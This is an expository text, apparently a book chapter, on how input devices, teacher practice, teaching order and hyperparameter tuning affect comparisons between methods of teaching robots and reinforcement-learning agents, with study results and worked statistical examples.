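Guiding a robot by hand can have an advantage over teleoperation in tasks that involve contact, because the teacher feels the object. In *KineDex* (2025), teachers used both methods to demonstrate five tasks with the same robot hand. Nearly all their hand-guided demonstrations succeeded, but only 39 per cent of the teleoperated ones did. Teachers often crushed a paper cup when picking it up by teleoperation.

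### Consistency and variety in the data

To find out why some recordings taught agents better than others, Li and colleagues measured how consistent the teacher's actions were. For every recorded state, they found the K most similar states in the data, judging similarity by the position of the robot, and compared the actions:

action variance = average of (action − average action in the K most similar states)²

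Low variance means the teacher did much the same thing each time the robot was in much the same position, which makes imitation easier. If a teacher passes an obstacle on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, a simple algorithm may learn the average and steer straight into the obstacle.

The researchers also measured state diversity, which is how widely the recorded states spread out. Diversity helps to keep small mistakes from compounding.

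Kinesthetic demonstrations were smoother and more consistent than the others on the drawer and the glass, but jerkier and less consistent on the sanitizer bottle. Teleoperation generally covered more varied states. Li and colleagues therefore tried combining some kinesthetic demonstrations with VR ones, and the best mixtures outperformed single-device data by 20 per cent on average. Choosing the best mixture after testing favours mixtures, so the true benefit may be smaller.

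Neither consistency nor diversity is enough to judge a device. A hundred identical demonstrations would be consistent, but they would teach an agent nothing about other starting positions. Demonstrations can also be diverse because the device is hard to use. When Li and colleagues asked other people to turn the glass over by teleoperation, the paths varied widely because the participants struggled to control the arm.

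### What teachers can do and what they prefer

Those people were twelve university students, half of whom described themselves as experts in training robots. They needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching before they felt confident. On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, they rated it lowest for mental demand and frustration but highest for physical demand. Most preferred it for getting a robot to do a particular task, but most would choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection.

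*DexDirect* shows how large the difference between devices can be. Ten people each controlled the same robot arm and hand in three ways, by guiding the arm with a handle, steering it with a tracked smartphone, and moving their own arm in front of a camera. The order varied between people. Each person had 11 minutes of timed work per device, spread over five tasks.

| | Handle | Smartphone | Camera |
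|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 481 | 151 | 28 |
| Successes per minute | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Overall workload | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| Physical demand | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.62 |

People worked faster and felt less burdened overall with the handle. Eleven minutes is too short to show how tiring the handle becomes over a day, which is probably what the students in the other study meant.

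The comparison has two weak points. First, the researchers designed the handle themselves but rebuilt the camera system's arm control from a published description. The rebuilt control responded so slowly that people struggled to press and release a key, and another laboratory's version might do better. Second, the researchers trained an agent only on demonstrations made with the handle. It succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, but they did not test how an agent would do with the same number of demonstrations from the other devices.

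### When the robot only repeats the recording

*How Should We Teach Robots?* compared kinesthetic teaching, a joystick and hand gestures. Eight people each demonstrated three tasks: putting a peg in a bowl, touching a measurement point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. Each task had two or three arrangements, which made 168 demonstrations. The robot replayed almost every demonstration at least three times.

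| | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay success: kinesthetic | 88.0% | 83.0% | 58.1% |
| Replay success: joystick | 99.2% | 80.3% | 53.1% |
| Replay success: gestures | 92.7% | 72.2% | 48.8% |
| Length: kinesthetic | 17.4 s | 19.5 s | 24.0 s |
| Length: joystick | 26.1 s | 39.2 s | 65.3 s |
| Length: gestures | 38.2 s | 41.6 s | 74.8 s |

The joystick came first on the peg task, which mostly involved reaching straight down, and kinesthetic teaching came first on the other two. Each device had only 16 demonstrations for the peg, 24 for the probe and 16 for the cable, and replays of the same recording are likely to succeed or fail together. The joystick's 11-point lead on the peg task amounts to about two demonstrations, and kinesthetic teaching's lead over the joystick on each of the other tasks amounts to less than one.

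The differences in length are much clearer, but they don't include time for the replay that kinesthetic data may need before an agent can learn from it. If someone has to watch one replay at the original speed, the peg task takes about 35 seconds with kinesthetic teaching and 26 with the joystick, and the probe task takes 39 seconds with either. Kinesthetic teaching is still faster on the cable task, at 48 seconds against 65, but a second replay to correct for lost force would bring it to 72.

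Workload also varied with the device. On a scale from 1 to 7, average mental demand was 1.71 for kinesthetic teaching, 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. The joystick was the least physically demanding, at 1.57.

The experiment measured only replay, so it doesn't show which device would train the best agent. A robot repeating a recording faces the same arrangement as the teacher did, while a trained agent has to cope with new arrangements and its own mistakes. In the sanitizer task, for example, the corrected replays completed the task, but agents trained on them did relatively badly.

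### The same device can win or lose

Studies disagree on how the VR controller and the spacemouse compare. In *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026), 25 people used both to control a robot arm. On two tasks that they could do slowly, success rates did not differ significantly. When they had to flip an object in a pan, they succeeded in 31.2 per cent of attempts with the VR controller and in none with the spacemouse. The flip needs a sudden turn of the wrist. The VR controller passed that movement on to the robot, while the spacemouse's software smoothed it into a steady motion. Most participants preferred the VR controller and found it less demanding.

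The students in the study by Li and colleagues mostly found VR mentally demanding and frustrating, partly because they had to keep resetting the position of the handset. In *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026), three people used both a spacemouse and VR to teach a robot to put a cube in a bowl. Agents taught with the spacemouse succeeded in 45.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 12.2 per cent for those taught with VR. All three studies used VR equipment from the Quest range, but they differed in tasks, teachers, software and measure of success, so the effect of using VR or a spacemouse in one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

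Software between the device and the motors can matter more than the device. In Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, a robot learned assembly tasks by reinforcement learning while one trained operator stepped in to correct it. The researchers compared an existing system that used a spacemouse with their own, which combined hand guidance with a new motor controller. They also tested the new controller with the spacemouse, which allowed them to separate the two changes. These are the averages over five runs of inserting a memory module into a computer:

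| | Amount of intervention | Seconds per insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Spacemouse, old controller | 8,780 | 5.20 |
| Spacemouse, new controller | 5,205 | 4.07 |
| Hand guidance, new controller | 3,325 | 4.00 |

About two-thirds of the 62 per cent reduction in intervention came with the new controller, as did nearly all the gain in speed. Without the middle row, the whole reduction would appear to come from hand guidance. The split might be different if hand guidance were tested with the old controller.

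The resistance teachers feel through a device also affects the agent. Li, Chappell and Rojas (2023), in *Immersive Demonstrations are the Key to Imitation Learning*, had ten people put a simulated rubber duck in a tray while wearing a glove that could resist their fingers. People gripped less hard with the resistance on, and so did agents trained on those demonstrations, even though the training data contained no force measurements. With one simple gripper, agents took 27.4 seconds when trained on demonstrations given without resistance and 14.3 seconds when trained on those given with it.

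Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, gave 15 people a handheld device that vibrated when they moved in ways the robot couldn't copy. The device, pictures shown after each demonstration, and a learning algorithm that gave such movements less influence together improved performance more than threefold compared with learning without the feedback. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the interface from that of the algorithm.

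The choice of measure can also affect which device performs better. Johannsmeier and Narang describe a 2025 experiment by Dall'Alba and Boriero, in which 20 people programmed an industrial robot. Programming with a gamepad took longer than kinesthetic teaching but led to shorter paths and gentler contact.

### Does the interface belong to the method?

Differences of this size can decide a comparison between demonstrations and another kind of feedback. Suppose ten people demonstrate for 11 minutes each, as in *DexDirect*, and another ten spend the same time giving preferences. At the 750 preferences an hour assumed in the Atari study, the second group gives 1,375. With the handle, the first group gives 481 demonstrations, so demonstrations come out ahead if each is worth more than about 3 preferences. With the camera, each has to be worth more than 49. If a demonstration is worth 30 preferences,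 as in the earlier invented example, demonstrations would come out ahead with the handle but not with the camera.

A poor input device is likely to harm demonstrations more than preferences, because choosing between two clips takes only a screen and two keys. If a study gives demonstrators an awkward controller, the difference it measures between the two methods may therefore come from the controller.

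Because nobody can demonstrate without a device, it makes sense to treat the device as part of the method when the question is which complete system to use. Akash and colleagues describe their experiment in those terms. Besides the VR controller and the spacemouse, they tested a system in which people did the task with their own hands while wearing a camera, and software converted the video into robot movements and matching images. Agents taught this way succeeded in 86.7 per cent of attempts, which the researchers attribute to the whole process from recording to training. Separating the recording method from the conversion software would make little sense, because they only work together. It also makes sense to treat the device as part of the method when circumstances rule out the alternatives, such as when the demonstrator is in another city and can't guide the robot by hand.

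The best device can also depend on the algorithm, which is another reason to treat the two as one. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) changed only how a simulated robot hand looked on the teacher's screen. Six beginners saw its real shape, six saw coloured markers on all the fingers, and six saw coloured markers on the thumb and index finger, with the rest in grey. Each group made 600 attempts to put a mug in a box. The researchers then trained two kinds of agent on equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each group. One kind observed a depth camera's point cloud and the robot's joint positions. The other observed only the positions of the markers and two points on the mug.

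| What the teacher saw | Successful demonstrations | Agent success: point cloud | Agent success: markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shape | 320 | 48% | 56% |
| All fingers coloured | 352 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger coloured | 441 | 46% | 57% |

The display that helped teachers most produced the weakest agents of one kind and the strongest of the other, though the latter led by only one point. With six teachers per group and such small gaps, the exact order is uncertain. But when only the thumb and index finger were coloured, agents gained 11 points from observing the markers, in all five training runs, while they gained nothing when all the fingers were coloured. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the display and the agent's observations together.

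The reply fails when the researcher wants a conclusion about demonstrations in general and people could have used a different device with the same learning algorithm. As with the gamepad in the Cart Pole example, the result then holds only for the device tested. A researcher who used the camera could conclude only that preferences beat camera-controlled demonstrations, not demonstrations in general.

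## How do practice, instructions and teaching order change the result?

People get better at teaching with practice, and some methods need more practice than others. A comparison can therefore depend on how long people practised before the recording began, what the researchers told them and which method they tried first. *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) describes a small pilot study in which all three may have affected the scores.

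### Sixteen students and two methods

Sixteen undergraduates in a first-semester computer science course taught agents Cart Pole and then Mountain Car. On each task, every student used both demonstration and evaluative feedback, with a practice session before each recorded one. A simulated coin toss decided which method came first. To demonstrate, students steered with two or three keys. To give feedback, they pressed one key to reward and another to punish an agent that learned by TAMER. Both learning algorithms used k-nearest neighbours, which predicts for a new state from the most similar states in the data, so neither method had an advantage from its type of model. Three students did not finish Mountain Car, which left 13.

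Demonstration did better than feedback on both tasks, but its lead depended on the order in which students used the methods. It was ahead when students' first methods were compared, but there was almost no difference between their second methods. Feedback did better when students had already demonstrated the task. Demonstration did slightly better in Mountain Car when it came second, but a good deal worse in Cart Pole.

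The coin toss had produced very uneven groups. Feedback came first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole and 9 of the 13 in Mountain Car. The Cart Pole scores for demonstrating first and for giving feedback second therefore come from the same two students. Knox and colleagues found that both scores were high, as they would be if those two were simply better teachers. Ability explains the Mountain Car results less well, because the four students who demonstrated first did slightly worse at demonstrating than the others. Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

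Knox and colleagues suspect that teaching by feedback needs more preparation than steering. Steering with keys is much like playing a video game, which computer science students have usually done a lot, while the feedback keys are "simple but alien". Students giving feedback also need to know beforehand what works, whereas those who steer the car soon find out. In Mountain Car, a beginner might punish the agent for reversing away from the goal, although it has to do that to build up speed. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest that people perform a new task themselves, or watch someone do it well, before they teach it by feedback.

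The Mountain Car result fits this second explanation better than the first. By then every student had used both sets of keys in Cart Pole, yet feedback still improved when it came second. Demonstrating first had probably given those students a better understanding of the hill.

Unfamiliar controls may also have affected the results in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, where hand gestures were the slowest way to demonstrate all three tasks. Seven of the eight teachers had never controlled a robot by gesture, and five had never guided one by hand. Before teaching the robot, they did the tasks themselves with one hand, which would have helped them understand the tasks but not the controls.

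### What the researchers said

The pilot study's handout had one note on demonstrating and four on giving feedback. According to one of the four, giving no feedback meant the recent behaviour was neutral. In TAMER as Knox and Stone first described it, the agent learns nothing when it receives no feedback, so a student who often withheld feedback to mean "neutral" would have supplied little data.

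After 11 students, the researchers began telling people to give feedback frequently. Feedback scores then rose on both tasks, but so did demonstration scores, which the advice about feedback probably doesn't explain. The later students may have been more able, or the experimenters may have become better at explaining the tasks. The rise in demonstration scores roughly shows how much scores would have risen without the new advice, so only the extra rise in feedback scores could be due to it. Even that would be uncertain with five students in the later group. Randomly assigning the two sets of instructions from the start would have given a clearer answer.

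Knox and colleagues also compared the Mountain Car results of their pilot study with those of a 2009 study by Knox and Stone. The teachers in the 2009 study, who gave feedback, had more preparation, and the researchers announced high scores to encourage competition. During teaching, their agents scored much closer to the pilot study's demonstrators, although the demonstrators still scored higher. Feedback can therefore do much better than it did in the pilot study. But the demonstrators had neither the extra preparation nor a high score to beat, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done under the same conditions.

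### How order biases a comparison

Let A be demonstration's lead over feedback, in points, when people have not yet tried either method. Suppose that whichever method comes second gains d points from the practice. Someone who gives feedback first then shows a lead of A + d for demonstration, and someone who demonstrates first shows a lead of A − d. With 14 people in the first order and 2 in the second, the average lead is

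[14(A + d) + 2(A − d)] / 16 = A + 0.75d.

If going second added 20 points to a method's score, the study would overstate demonstration's lead by 15 points, because 14 of the 16 people gave feedback first. In general, if going second adds d points and a share p of people give feedback first, the bias is (2p − 1)d. That would be about 0.38d with the Mountain Car groups and zero with equal groups. Flipping a fair coin for each person would produce a split of 14 to 2 or worse only about once in 240 studies, but researchers can guarantee equal groups by shuffling 16 slips of paper, eight for each order.

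Equal groups remove the bias only if both methods gain the same amount from going second. Suppose demonstration gains d₁ and feedback gains d₂. With equal groups, the average lead is

[(A + d₁) + (A − d₂)] / 2 = A + (d₁ − d₂) / 2,

so half the difference between the two gains remains. With invented numbers, let demonstration lead by 25 points among beginners, and let going second add 10 points to demonstration and 30 to feedback. A balanced study reports a lead of 15. Among people who have practised the other method first, the lead is 25 + 10 − 30 = 5. The balanced result is halfway between the two and is correct for neither beginners nor people with some experience.

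The pilot study's Cart Pole scores do not fit the assumption of a shared gain, since demonstration did worse when it came second. The 0.75d therefore illustrates the bias that such uneven groups can produce, but does not estimate the bias in that experiment. Because 14 of the 16 students gave feedback first, the Cart Pole result mostly compares feedback from beginners with demonstrations from people who had just given feedback.

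Medical researchers have the same problem when they give each patient two treatments in turn. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, simulated 4,000 trials of 32 patients, with 16 in each treatment order. The active treatment raised scores by 2 points, and all scores fell by 2 points in the second period. The usual analysis recovered the right effect on average, because the fall affected both orders equally. When 1 point of the active treatment's benefit carried over into the next period, the same analysis estimated the effect at 1.5 points on average. A model that estimated the carry-over separately gave the correct 2 points, but with about three times the variance, so a trial would need roughly three times as many patients to be as precise.

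In studies of computer interfaces, unequal gains are called asymmetric skill transfer. MacKenzie, in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, recommends checking for it by comparing the overall scores of the groups that used the methods in different orders. The algebra above shows that if the two groups are equally able, the sum of a person's two scores differs between them by d₁ − d₂, which is twice the remaining bias. However, the check compares different people, so a study of 16 could easily miss a large difference. If researchers have reason to expect unequal transfer, MacKenzie advises giving each method to a separate group. This suits a comparison of demonstration with feedback, since people learn a task by demonstrating it. It needs a larger study, though, because differences between people then add to the noise.

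With three or more methods, rotating the order does not balance the effect of practice with one method on the next. In the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, method B comes straight after A in two groups out of three and so benefits most from any practice with A. Three methods need all six possible orders for each method to come straight after every other equally often, but four methods need only four orders.

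### Scores during teaching and afterwards

Knox and colleagues measured both online and offline performance. Online performance was the score during the teaching episodes. For feedback, this was the agent's score as it learned, but for demonstration it was the student's own score at the controls. To measure offline performance, they froze the learned policy after each teaching episode and ran it for 1,000 episodes.

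In Mountain Car, agents taught by feedback scored about the same offline as they had during teaching, while agents taught by demonstration did much worse than the students who taught them. In Cart Pole, demonstration agents again did worse than their teachers, but feedback agents did better offline than online. Part of this gain arises because a policy tested at the end of an episode has already received all of that episode's feedback. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the agents should then have kept it in the next teaching episode, and they did not.

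The choice of measure can therefore favour one method. Online performance is the right measure if failed attempts during teaching are expensive. But it overrates demonstration when the aim is to judge the finished agent, because it counts the teacher's skill as the agent's. The 2009 comparison with better-prepared teachers used only online scores, so feedback would probably have looked even better on offline scores.

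People who give feedback also see what the agent has learned so far and can concentrate on its mistakes, whereas most demonstration systems hide this until the teaching is over. *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra information helps demonstrators. Forty-eight people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to set a table and mix potting soil. All could have the robot replay what it had learned. Some also had a headset showing a simulated robot performing the learned movements in the room, some had a language model's written comments on their plan and demonstrations, and some had both.

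Robots completed 19 per cent of the tasks on average when teachers had only the replay, 32 per cent with the headset, 31 per cent with the comments and 56 per cent with both. People who had both also predicted their robot's performance more accurately than those who had only the replay, but they spent longer teaching, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. If a study gave such help to demonstrators but not to people giving feedback, it would be comparing the help as well as the methods.

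### Practice for a set time or to a set standard

The simplest rule is to give everyone the same practice time, such as ten minutes per method. This suits studies of first-time users, who will not practise for long. But ten minutes may be plenty for learning keyboard controls like those in a video game and far too little for learning to judge an agent's actions. The study would then measure one method near its best and the other while people are still learning it.

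Researchers can instead let people practise until they reach a set standard, and count the practice as part of the effort the method requires. This is closer to what happens when a company employs the same teachers for months. But it is hard to choose equally demanding standards for different methods. Nobody can say whether balancing the pole for 200 steps is as hard as agreeing with an expert on nine clips out of ten. Some people will also never reach the standard. If the study drops them, the method with the harder standard keeps only its best teachers and gains an unfair advantage.

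The standard also has to measure teaching skill, which is different from skill at the task. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, recruited 20 people who knew nothing about robotics. The participants moved real objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual robot gripper following their fingertips, and software turned the movements into training data for a robot arm. Each person made 90 practice demonstrations of lifting a prism-shaped block. For half of them, the headset also displayed guides to the path, the angle of the grip and the speed. Everyone then recorded 30 new demonstrations per task without guides, and the researchers trained a separate agent on each set. These are the agents' average success rates:

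| | Guided practice | Unguided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects in order, after practice | 55% | 0% |

Ninety demonstrations of unguided practice barely changed the agents' performance. On the prism, all ten people with guided practice improved more than anyone in the other group. Yet every demonstration used for training, including those from before the practice, had worked when the researchers replayed it on the robot. A standard based on successful demonstrations would have passed everyone at the start, when their agents were failing more than three-quarters of the time. The success of an agent trained on the person's demonstrations would be a better standard, but takes much longer to test.

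The guided group had learned to be consistent. In a simulated grasping task, Sun and colleagues trained agents on scripted demonstrations that all succeeded. When the path, grip and timing stayed the same across demonstrations, the agents succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts. When any one of these varied, they succeeded in 10 per cent or fewer. The researchers had chosen consistency as the goal by testing which demonstrations worked best for one learning algorithm limited to 30 demonstrations, and they did not test whether the same training would help with other algorithms. This kind of teacher training adapts people to an algorithm, much as tuning adapts an algorithm to a task. If a study trains demonstrators this way but gives people using other teaching methods only a page of instructions, demonstration has an advantage that is not reflected in the number of demonstrations.

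General advice may not be enough either. A separately recruited group of ten people received warnings about things like speed and collisions, both during practice and while recording. Their agents succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts on the prism, 27 per cent on the cube and none on the two-object task, about the same as with unguided practice.

### Novices and experts

Teachers classed as experts may have expertise that does not help them teach. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, had 40 students teach a robot to recognise household objects. The 40 per cent who had programmed robots before differed from the others in how many images of each object they gave the robot, but the robot's accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Programming a robot may give people little practice at choosing good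 examples. A study of this size could also have missed a small difference in accuracy.

Expertise causes a bigger problem when teachers using one method have more of it than teachers using another. In the Atari study, an expert player gave the demonstrations and contractors gave the human preferences. This makes sense for building a good agent, since judging clips takes less skill than playing well. But the demonstration results depend on having an expert, and a household without one might find preferences the better choice.

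### What one session cannot show

The students in Ayub and colleagues' study each came for five visits of about 20 to 30 minutes. Half taught a robot whose learning algorithm forgot objects from earlier visits as it learned new ones, and half taught a robot whose algorithm was designed to remember them. A single session would have missed this main difference between the algorithms, because on the first visit neither robot had earlier objects to forget. The gap in accuracy between the algorithms changed significantly from visit to visit.

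Differences between teachers can last a long time. Sun and colleagues brought the same 20 people back after about two months, without refresher training. Agents taught by the people who had had guided practice picked up five kinds of fruit in 85 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 46 per cent for the others. On a task with an obstacle in the way, the figures were 49 and 25 per cent. Medical trials often leave a gap between two treatments so that the first can wear off. These results suggest such a gap would do little to stop skill at one teaching method from affecting how well people teach with the next.

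Most of this evidence comes from students and laboratories. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study with people who look after older adults, including nurses, therapists and relatives, but reports no results. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms in a house built for research. One group will come three times, first for training with videos of an expert, then to teach set tasks with automated feedback, and finally to teach tasks they choose themselves. The other group will skip the training visit.

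That design gives the trained group an extra visit to practice with the robot. The researchers plan to adjust for time on task, number of demonstrations and number of visits, but the adjustment will depend on assumptions about how practice helps. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their untrained group the same number of practice demonstrations. None of these multi-visit studies compares demonstration with feedback or preferences, so we don't know whether feedback would have caught up if the students in the pilot study had come back the following week.

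## How does tuning change which method comes out ahead?

Tuning improves the algorithm that learns from people, much as practice with a method makes people better at teaching with it. Before reporting a result, researchers usually try several values of hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each update changes the policy), the size of the neural network or, for TAMER, the window for assigning credit. A method tends to score higher when researchers tune it more, whether or not it is the better method.

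### New methods against default baselines

Many papers compare a new method with an older one, called the baseline. The new method's inventors have often spent months tuning it to the tasks in the study, while the baseline may run with default settings that someone else chose for other tasks.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) pretend to have invented a simple learner and test it on Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. They compare it with DQN, a well-known deep Q-learning algorithm, which they run with settings tuned for another task. The new learner looks much better. But when they retune DQN for Lunar Lander, DQN improves so much that they can no longer claim the new learner is better.

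Patterson and colleagues also re-examined a 2018 comparison between SAC, then a new algorithm, and an older one, DDPG, in which agents made a simulated cheetah run. The 2018 paper listed tuned settings for SAC but not the exact settings for DDPG, and they found that it had under-reported how well DDPG can perform. Apart from tuning, the software connecting DDPG to the task may have had a bug, and some of SAC's code began training with 10,000 random steps that the paper did not mention. Without those steps, SAC scored lower than published.

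Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied tuning on a much larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, which took nearly a million hours of GPU time. All the algorithms learned only from fixed recordings. Some were imitation learners, such as behavioural cloning, and others used offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the rewards in the recordings. Half the datasets came from Atari games, where the researchers ran five of the algorithms. The other half came from continuous-control tasks, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces on a robot's joints. Most algorithms got about 200 trials per dataset, each with different settings.

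The researchers scored each policy on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the average return in the recordings. They combined the scores in two ways. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below 1, with any score above 1 counting as no shortfall.

For comparison, several algorithms were also run with their inventors' own code and recommended settings, or the closest available. These included BCQ, which keeps the agent's actions close to those in the data, and IQL, which learns how good actions are without evaluating any that the data lacks. With the recommended settings, BCQ was ahead of IQL across the 49 datasets common to both sets of runs, but with tuned settings, IQL was ahead on both measures. The code also differed, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

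Behavioural cloning, the usual baseline for learning from demonstrations, also ranked higher after tuning. Earlier rankings often put it near the bottom, but it now came near the middle in continuous control. On Atari, a version that copies only the higher-scoring recordings came first and ordinary cloning came second. Some of this rise may be due to the different datasets. Even so, a study that compares a carefully tuned preference method with cloning at default settings is likely to underestimate what demonstrations can do.

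### Settings matter more than seeds

Researchers often repeat each condition with several random seeds to guard against chance, but they may try only a handful of settings. Omi and colleagues studied 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset and found that scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92 per cent of them, or 83 per cent after outliers were removed. Running a method with more seeds when its settings are poor only gives a more precise measurement of a poor result.

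The 92 per cent depends partly on how widely the researchers searched, because a wider range takes in more bad settings. Chance also affected each trial, which adds to the apparent effect of the settings. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much as they did across seeds, so seeds matter a good deal when two well-tuned methods have similar scores.

### Why equal numbers of trials can be unequal

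Patterson and colleagues treat giving every method the same tuning budget as a minimum for a fair comparison. Even with equal budgets, one algorithm's hyperparameters can get a much coarser search than another's. For example, with six trials per algorithm, a researcher might try six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter, but for an algorithm with two, three values of one combined with two values of the other.

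Random trials have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method works only when each of its important hyperparameters is in the correct third of its range. With one important hyperparameter, a third of random trials succeed, and ten trials include a success 98 per cent of the time. With three, 1 trial in 27 succeeds, and ten trials include a success 31 per cent of the time. Fifty trials raise that to 85 per cent.

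This calculation depends on the number of hyperparameters that matter, which may be far smaller than the total. VQ-BeT, an imitation learner in the JumpStart study, had twelve tuned hyperparameters, but on a typical task three of them accounted for about three-quarters of the measured influence on its score. So giving it twice as many trials as an algorithm with six hyperparameters would not necessarily be fairer.

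The search range matters too. Suppose an algorithm works only with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. A search from 0.00001 to 0.01 that gives each factor of ten an equal share will place two-thirds of its trials outside the useful range. Someone who already knows the algorithm can search only the useful range and get three times as many useful trials from the same budget. The inventors of a new method usually know the useful range for their own method but not for the baseline.

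A hyperparameter's range can also be too narrow. Omi and colleagues checked whether the best trials often had a hyperparameter near the edge of its range. For nine of the ten algorithms, this was about as common in the best 10% of trials as in trials overall, so wider ranges would probably not have helped much. Their published figures for this check leave out Diffusion Policy, the algorithm Li and colleagues used to compare devices for steering a robot arm. Its learning-rate range stopped at 0.001 instead of 0.01, and it was one of the two weakest algorithms in continuous control. A higher learning rate might have helped it or made no difference.

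Even the number of trials differed, with VQ-BeT getting about 155 per dataset on average and behavioural cloning getting 200. Trials also take different amounts of computing time, so a fixed number of GPU-hours allows more trials for a fast algorithm than for a slow one. It is defensible to give each method either the same number of trials or the same computing time, but the two rules can produce different winners.

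### The expected best of K trials

A researcher who can afford five trials needs to know how good the best of five is likely to be, which may differ a lot from the best of 200. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, used a measure of this kind to compare 15 ways of training agents. Some methods imitated an expert program, some learned from reward and some did both. If X₁ to X_K are the scores of K trials with randomly chosen settings, the measure is

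S(K) = E[max(X₁, …, X_K)],

the average best score over all the ways the random choices could turn out.

Nobody has to repeat the search many times to estimate it. The researchers ran 50 random trials of each method on each task, and any K of those 50 can stand for a smaller search. With n trials sorted from the lowest score x₁ to the highest xₙ, the average best score over every possible group of K is

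Ŝ(K) = Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, K − 1) / C(n, K), summing from i = K to n.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score xᵢ is the best in its group when the other K − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it. Suppose four trials score 40, 40, 70 and 90. Of the six possible pairs, one has a best score of 40, two have 70 and three have 90, so the estimate for K = 2 is (40 + 140 + 270) / 6 = 75.

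The measure can show one method overtaking another as the budget grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A scores 90 with 10 per cent of its settings and 40 with the rest, while method B scores 70 whatever its settings. The chance that K trials of A all miss the good settings is 0.9ᴷ, so A's expected best score is

S(K) = 90 − 50 × 0.9ᴷ.

| Trials of each method (K) | A's expected best | B's expected best |
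|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 70 |
| 5 | 60.5 | 70 |
| 8 | 68.5 | 70 |
| 9 | 70.6 | 70 |
| 20 | 83.9 | 70 |
| 50 | 89.7 | 70 |

B leads until K reaches 9. A paper that gave each method five trials would report a win for B by nearly 10 points, and one that gave each method 50 would report a win for A by almost 20. Each result would be correct for its budget. Plotting S(K) for each method shows readers where the lead changes and which method leads at their own budget. The curves also show how unequal tuning can favor either method. A wins by 20 points if it is the new method with 50 trials and B is the baseline with one, but B wins by 25 if it is the new method and A is the baseline with one random setting.

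A's best score after nine trials averages 70.6, but in any one search it is either 90, with a probability of 61 per cent, or 40. From seven trials onwards, A beats B more often than not, although its expected score is still lower. For someone who will tune only once and must avoid a failure, the chance of ending up with 40 may matter more than the average, so it helps to show the spread around each curve.

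Weihs and colleagues plotted such curves for budgets of up to 45 trials. With 10 trials, on a task of crossing a grid without stepping in lava, their new method of learning from demonstrations and reward had an expected score of 0.96, the same as a simpler combination of the two. When the expert gave random advice near the goal, the new method's expected score was 0.94 and the simpler one's was 0.20. Every method had the same number of trials, but these varied only the learning rate for the simplest method and three hyperparameters for the most complex. This probably disadvantaged the more complex methods, including some of the researchers' own.

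### Good scores come before stable rankings

In the JumpStart data, most of the improvement in continuous-control scores came within 25 to 50 trials, which Omi and colleagues suggest as a practical budget. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a researcher who stops tuning when the scores level off may have agents that perform well but still misjudge which algorithm is best.

To measure how well two rankings agree, they used Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of algorithms and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Without ties,

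τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. Suppose one study ranks four methods A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Only one of the six pairs, A and B, has changed places, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Kendall's τ gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, so the ranking A, B, D, C also has a τ of 0.67 with the first study, even though A still wins. With ten methods, swapping the top two still leaves τ at about 0.96, so a study that reports a high τ should also report whether the winner changed.

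Rankings probably settle slowly because the leading algorithms often have similar scores. On the study's 28 datasets from MuJoCo, a simulator in which agents run, balance, reach or push, seven of the ten algorithms had interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035. When scores are this close, an improvement too small to notice on a graph can change the order. On Atari, by contrast, the rankings came close to their final order within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. One reason may be that BCQ was so far behind the others there that tuning never changed its place.

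### The choice of tasks can change the winner

Even with full tuning, the winner depends on which tasks are tested. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, came first across all 57 continuous-control datasets. Omi and colleagues then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and counted how often a different algorithm came first on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

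| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
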